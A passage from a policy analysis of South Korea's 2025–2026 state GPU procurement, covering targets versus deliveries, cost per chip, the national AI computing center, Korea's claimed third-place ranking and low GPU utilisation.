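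### The points in dispute

The 2025 committee and Ha treat compute as the condition for taking part, while Kim Jin-hyung gives priority to using AI and Lee Je-hyun blames the way organisations treat skilled staff. Records of how many applicants are waiting for the state's GPUs, and how much of the time the chips stand idle, would help to decide whether compute or adoption is the bottleneck. So would surveying companies that do not use AI about whether they lack computing power, data, skills or a reason to use it. The answer may differ between a laboratory training a large model and a parts factory that needs a few GPUs.

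Ahn and Ha disagree less about foundation models than their slogans suggest. Ahn would keep the core capability, and Ha is willing to reconsider the national project. They differ over how much money and talent should go into general-purpose models. It would help to know whether the best Korean models are catching up or falling further behind, whether Korean customers choose them when American ones are available, and how well open-source models could replace both. The 18 days in June are a natural test, if the companies that lost access will say how it affected them.

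The argument over rank is harder to settle with data, because officials keep redefining third place. One could check whether the main rankings agree on Korea's position, and whether rises in them have coincided with higher productivity, exports or use of Korean AI abroad. If they have not, Lim's and Ha's own measures would be better targets. Chang's objection needs different evidence, such as whether workers and patients are better off where AI has been introduced, and whether projects that consulted residents and unions took longer or had fewer problems later.

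## What the compute investment has delivered and where Korea ranks

By October 2026 the South Korean state had ordered about 32,000 GPUs, and 13,100 of them were in service. Ministers more often quote 260,000, but four-fifths of that figure is plans by private companies.

### Targets, orders and deliveries

The government's first target was 30,000 GPUs by 2030. In February 2025, Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, wanted to reach it by early 2027, with about 15,000 in the first year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*. When asked for the scientific basis for the target, Yoo said that ChatGPT had reportedly taken 15,000 GPUs to train and that Korea would need about twice as many.

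On 20 February 2025 국가인공지능위원회, the committee where Yeom was vice chair, approved a nearer-term target of 18,000 chips by mid-2026. A new national supercomputer would hold 8,000 of them. The ministries explained the other 10,000 with an example in which ten companies each use 2,000 Nvidia H100s for half a year to develop a model.

In April 2025 the government proposed 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) for 10,000 GPUs, about four-fifths of a supplementary AI budget. In a follow-up paper on 15 April, the ministries also set aside 172.3 billion won to rent 2,600 GPUs, because companies needed compute before the new chips could arrive. In July the cloud companies NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao won the contracts and offered about 13,000 GPUs for the 1.46 trillion won.

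The targets then grew much faster than the purchases:

| Announced | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | 30,000 | 2030 |
| 20 February 2025 | 18,000 | Mid-2026 |
| Mid-2025 | 50,000 | 2030, which the ministry later moved to 2028 |
| 29 August 2025 | Up to 37,000 | End of 2026 |
| 13 October 2025 | 200,000, public and private | 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 260,000, of which 50,000 public | 2030 |

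The Asia Business Daily reported that Bae Kyung-hoon, Yoo's successor, announced the figure of 37,000 GPUs on a visit to a Kakao data center. It was based on the assumption that the state would buy 15,000 in 2026. Bae gave the 200,000 figure in opening remarks to a parliamentary audit, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025). Less than three weeks later, Nvidia promised to supply 260,000 GPUs: 50,000 each to the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 to Naver. In The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond the AI Factory*, Kim Joungho of KAIST called this the minimum and wanted at least a million. Kim also thought Nvidia had its own reasons for the deal, including replacing the Chinese market and gaining access to Korean memory chips.

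A year later, the science ministry had to explain the figure of 260,000 GPUs to Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker. According to *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026), the ministry said that the companies' total of 210,000 is the sum of their own announcements and that none of them has made a commitment to the government. SK Telecom plans to start service in stages from 2029, Hyundai is still working out the details, and Samsung will spread its purchases over several years.

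The state's own GPUs stood as follows on 8 October 2026:

| GPUs | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with the 2025 budget | 13,100 | In service |
| For the national supercomputer | 8,500 | Under construction |
| Bought in 2026 and delivered | 2,608 | Under installation |
| Bought in 2026, not yet delivered | 7,096 | Due between October 2026 and February 2027 |

The ministry nevertheless described about 35,000 GPUs as "secured". It counts a GPU when it signs the contract, and it counts each of the newest chips as more than one because they are faster. By the end of August the ministry had recorded 80% of the 2026 purchase budget as spent, but only 27% of the chips had arrived by early October. The companies had received half the contract money in July as an advance, and NIPA, the agency that runs the program, was holding the rest of the recorded spending.

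The state missed the committee's target of 18,000 GPUs by mid-2026, mainly because the supercomputer was late. It also cannot meet the target of 37,000 by the end of 2026, because it ordered only 9,704 GPUs that year instead of 15,000.

### What a GPU costs

The main reason for the smaller order was price.

| Budget | Won | GPUs | Won per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 estimate, for H100s | 0.8 trillion | 10,000 | 80 million |
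| April 2025 budget proposal | 1.46 trillion | 10,000 | 146 million |
| 2025 purchase, all GPUs | 1.46 trillion | 13,000 | 112 million |
| 2025 purchase, GPUs for government use | 1.46 trillion | 10,456 | 140 million |
| 2026 purchase | 2.08 trillion | 9,704 | 214 million |
| 2027 draft budget | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 | 385 million |

These figures cover more than the price of the chips, because the 2025 money also paid for servers and for the system that runs the GPUs as a single service. It didn't pay for new buildings, because the cloud companies put the machines in data centers they already had.

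The 2025 purchase cost 23% less per GPU than planned, but only 4% less when counting just the government's GPUs, because the companies keep the rest for their own business. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the government's share as 6,120 of NHN Cloud's 7,656 GPUs, 2,296 of Naver Cloud's 3,056 and 2,040 of Kakao's 2,424. That makes 10,456 GPUs, at about 140 million won each. The companies' share is presumably part of what they receive for housing and running the machines.

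The 2026 order consists of 7,688 B300s and 2,016 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) reported the ministry's explanation that memory and storage had become more expensive. Korean companies lead the world in memory, so higher prices raise the state's tax revenue as well as its costs as a buyer. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly created a Future Fund to invest excess tax revenue from the chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

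The draft budget for 2027 put 3.85 trillion won toward 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The price per GPU is probably a little under 385 million won, because this budget line also covers some rentals. Most of the increase since 2025 appears to reflect faster chips. The ministry's conversion implies that one Vera Rubin does the work of two to three B200s, the main chip of the 2025 purchase. On that basis, the state would pay roughly 130 to 190 million won for the equivalent of a B200, compared with 140 million in 2025.

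### The National AI Computing Center

In January 2025 the government proposed building the center through a company owned jointly by public and private investors, at a cost of about 2 trillion won. Under the February plan, the company would have 400 billion won of equity by 2030. It could also borrow from a pool of up to 2.5 trillion won in state-backed loans, and other private data centers could apply for the rest. The center would need paying customers to repay any loans.

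The plan also set a quota for Korean AI chips, which were to make up 50% of the center's capacity by 2030. In the April paper this had already become "up to 50%", a maximum rather than a target.

The first call for bidders ran from January to May 2025. The ministries expected to found the company by October, start work in November and open the center by 2027. But the tender failed, and so did a second attempt, Financial News reported in July 2025. In consultations early that year, the head of an industry association had warned officials that companies would need exceptional incentives, including help with power and demand. After the second failure, Bae promised companies more autonomy, simpler permits and possibly state land on long leases.

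A consortium led by Samsung SDS eventually won the project. Its other members include Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT, Samsung Electronics and the regional government. The joint company, the Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), started in June 2026, eight months behind the original schedule. It broke ground on 3 August in Haenam, in the far southwest. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reported that the site has 40 megawatts of power and that investment will exceed 2 trillion won between 2026 and 2030. KOACC plans to have 15,000 AI chips there by 2028. It will offer some compute from 2027 through Samsung SDS's existing data center.

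The terms in 2026 were much looser than those of early 2025. Officials told reporters after the ceremony that 15,000 GPUs was a target from the original proposal and that they had not chosen a chip, according to Money Today's *"B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible"*. They described the center as privately run. KOACC and its member companies will decide later how much compute goes to public users, though the ministry would like government projects and researchers to come first. Neither report gives the ownership shares or mentions a quota for Korean chips. Han describes a research zone where Korean NPU makers can test their products, a much smaller promise than a quota.

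Keeping the choice of chip open is sensible, but it makes the center's size uncertain. At the price in the 2027 draft budget, 2 trillion won would buy about 5,200 Vera Rubin chips, with nothing left for the building. KOACC will need cheaper chips or more money to reach 15,000, unless it counts each new chip as several older ones.

### Is Korea third?

In February 2025, South Korean ministries used indexes from Stanford, Oxford, Tortoise Media and Boston Consulting Group to estimate roughly where the country ranked. They placed the United States and China far ahead, and Korea in a group with Singapore, the United Kingdom and France.

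Korea's rank varies widely by indicator. In a May 2024 Stanford count of foundation models, Korea tied with Israel for third place with 10 models, behind the United States with 133 and China with 55. Korea had less than a fifth of China's total, so even a high rank can leave a country far behind the leaders. The count also didn't measure the models' quality. In Tortoise's 2024 ranking for AI talent, Korea came 13th.

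The index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis does measure quality. It combines nine tests, including office work, coding, scientific reasoning, factual accuracy and the handling of long documents. The science ministry commissioned it to test the four models then competing in the national foundation model project, and 아이뉴스24's report of 13 August 2026 gives the scores:

| Model | Developer | Score | Result of the state competition on 18 August |
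|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the competition, and experts and users gave most of the others. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government dropped the startup with the best international result. The ministry said it wanted to know whether a model was good in general or only tuned to particular tests. That concern is reasonable, but anyone who now judges Korea by the three remaining teams will underrate the country.

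These scores don't show whether Korea is third, because the index ranks models, not countries. They also can't be compared with scores for models released since. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists two new versions of the index in the first week of September, one of which replaced the banking test and made a coding test harder.

The government's next project is a better guide to how far Korea is behind China, because its scale suggests that officials don't think the gap is small. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won in a model meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data, and companies have to match the state's investment. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said the companies in the existing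 project had told the ministry that they could not compete at the frontier without pooling resources in this way.

A March 2024 estimate that still circulates put Korea 1.3 years behind the United States, compared with 0.9 years for China and 1.0 for Europe. The February 2025 plan quotes it, but it predates every model in the table.

Developers' choices also suggest a large gap. *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, cites a Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on the sharing platform Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3% of them on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. The newspaper has an interest in this result, and the count covers published experiments, not commercial use. None of the 102 Korean companies in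 the think tank's survey said it used Chinese AI services.

The official compute comparisons are old. Korea had 1,961 H100s in 2023, when Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. Meta trained a large model on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days, while LG used 512 for 120 days to train a much smaller one. The plan's only Chinese figure comes from DeepSeek, which said it used 2,000 slightly weaker chips for its R1 model, about as many chips as Korea had in total in 2023. The 13,100 GPUs in state service in October 2026 are less than a tenth of what either American company had three years earlier, although most of them are faster.

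The gap in spending is similar. The GPU budgets for 2025 through 2027 total 7.4 trillion won, about 1% of the 730 trillion won that OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 they would invest in American data centers over four years. In February 2025, France, one of Korea's rivals for third place, announced a plan for 163 trillion won of data center investment. Much of the foreign money is private, so a fairer comparison would include the 210,000 GPUs of Korean companies, if they arrive.

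### Compute or adoption?

In early 2025 the shortage of chips was real, as waiting lists at Korean universities showed. By late 2026 the evidence of a shortage was more mixed. The ministry distributed its first purchase in stages. About 4,000 chips went to companies and researchers in February 2026, 3,000 to national projects in April and 3,000 to foundation model teams in August, by the Asia Business Daily's figures. Average use rose from 26.8% in March to 51.5% in September.

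The headline of Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* is misleading. The chips are used about half the time, and the ministry says practically all of them have been assigned to users. It also says that experienced users reach only 50 to 60% utilization. If that is right, September's figure is close to normal. The delay is harder to excuse. It took about six months to get from contract to allocation and another five to reach 50% use, which is a long time when newer chips soon overtake the old ones.

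A smaller program, in which the state rents GPUs for companies and others, has done worse. 남 and 한 (2026), in *"정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백"*, reported that 350 of the program's 478 GPUs in 2026 ran less than half the time, about the same proportion as in 2025. The ministry was still looking for the reasons and did not explain how it calculates use. Some projects may have requested too many GPUs or need them only at certain stages. Others may lack staff who can spread a training job over many GPUs. In the 2023 survey, AI companies rated the shortage of staff a bigger problem (4.25 out of 5) than the shortage of compute (3.62).

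Korean NPUs face a bigger adoption problem. Of the 201 that the state assigned to users in 2025, only 26 were running a service. For 89, the largest group, users were still converting models to run on them. The program's original plan was to use Korean chips to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

So the bottleneck depends on the user. A team that wants to compete with the best Chinese models needs far more compute than Korea has given anyone so far. Most other users would probably benefit less from more chips than from engineers, quicker allocation and lower costs. AI companies said in June 2026 that cost and access mattered more than the number of GPUs, according to 메트로신문's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026). The head of Stanford's AI Index likewise advised Korea to develop specialised models for industry instead of competing with the United States and China on very large general ones,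 according to 김 (2026), *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*.

Bae seemed to agree in August 2026, when he said the priority was now to spread the use of AI in industry and daily life (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원"*). Twelve days later, his ministry's draft 2027 budget gave 5.6 trillion won to top-level models and technology and 1.9 trillion won to AI services and their use.

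It is too early to credit the GPU purchases with any change in Korea's position. The August scores are weak evidence of their effect, because the foundation model teams relied on rented GPUs in 2025 and left 2,232 of the purchased ones unused until August, so the ministry passed these on to companies and researchers. The other projects have had their GPUs for less than a year, and usage figures show only that the chips were busy, not whether the work was good or would have happened anyway. The second purchase has had no time to produce results. Its first 480 GPUs went on offer in October for a free 43-day trial (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*), and regular service will begin in 2027.
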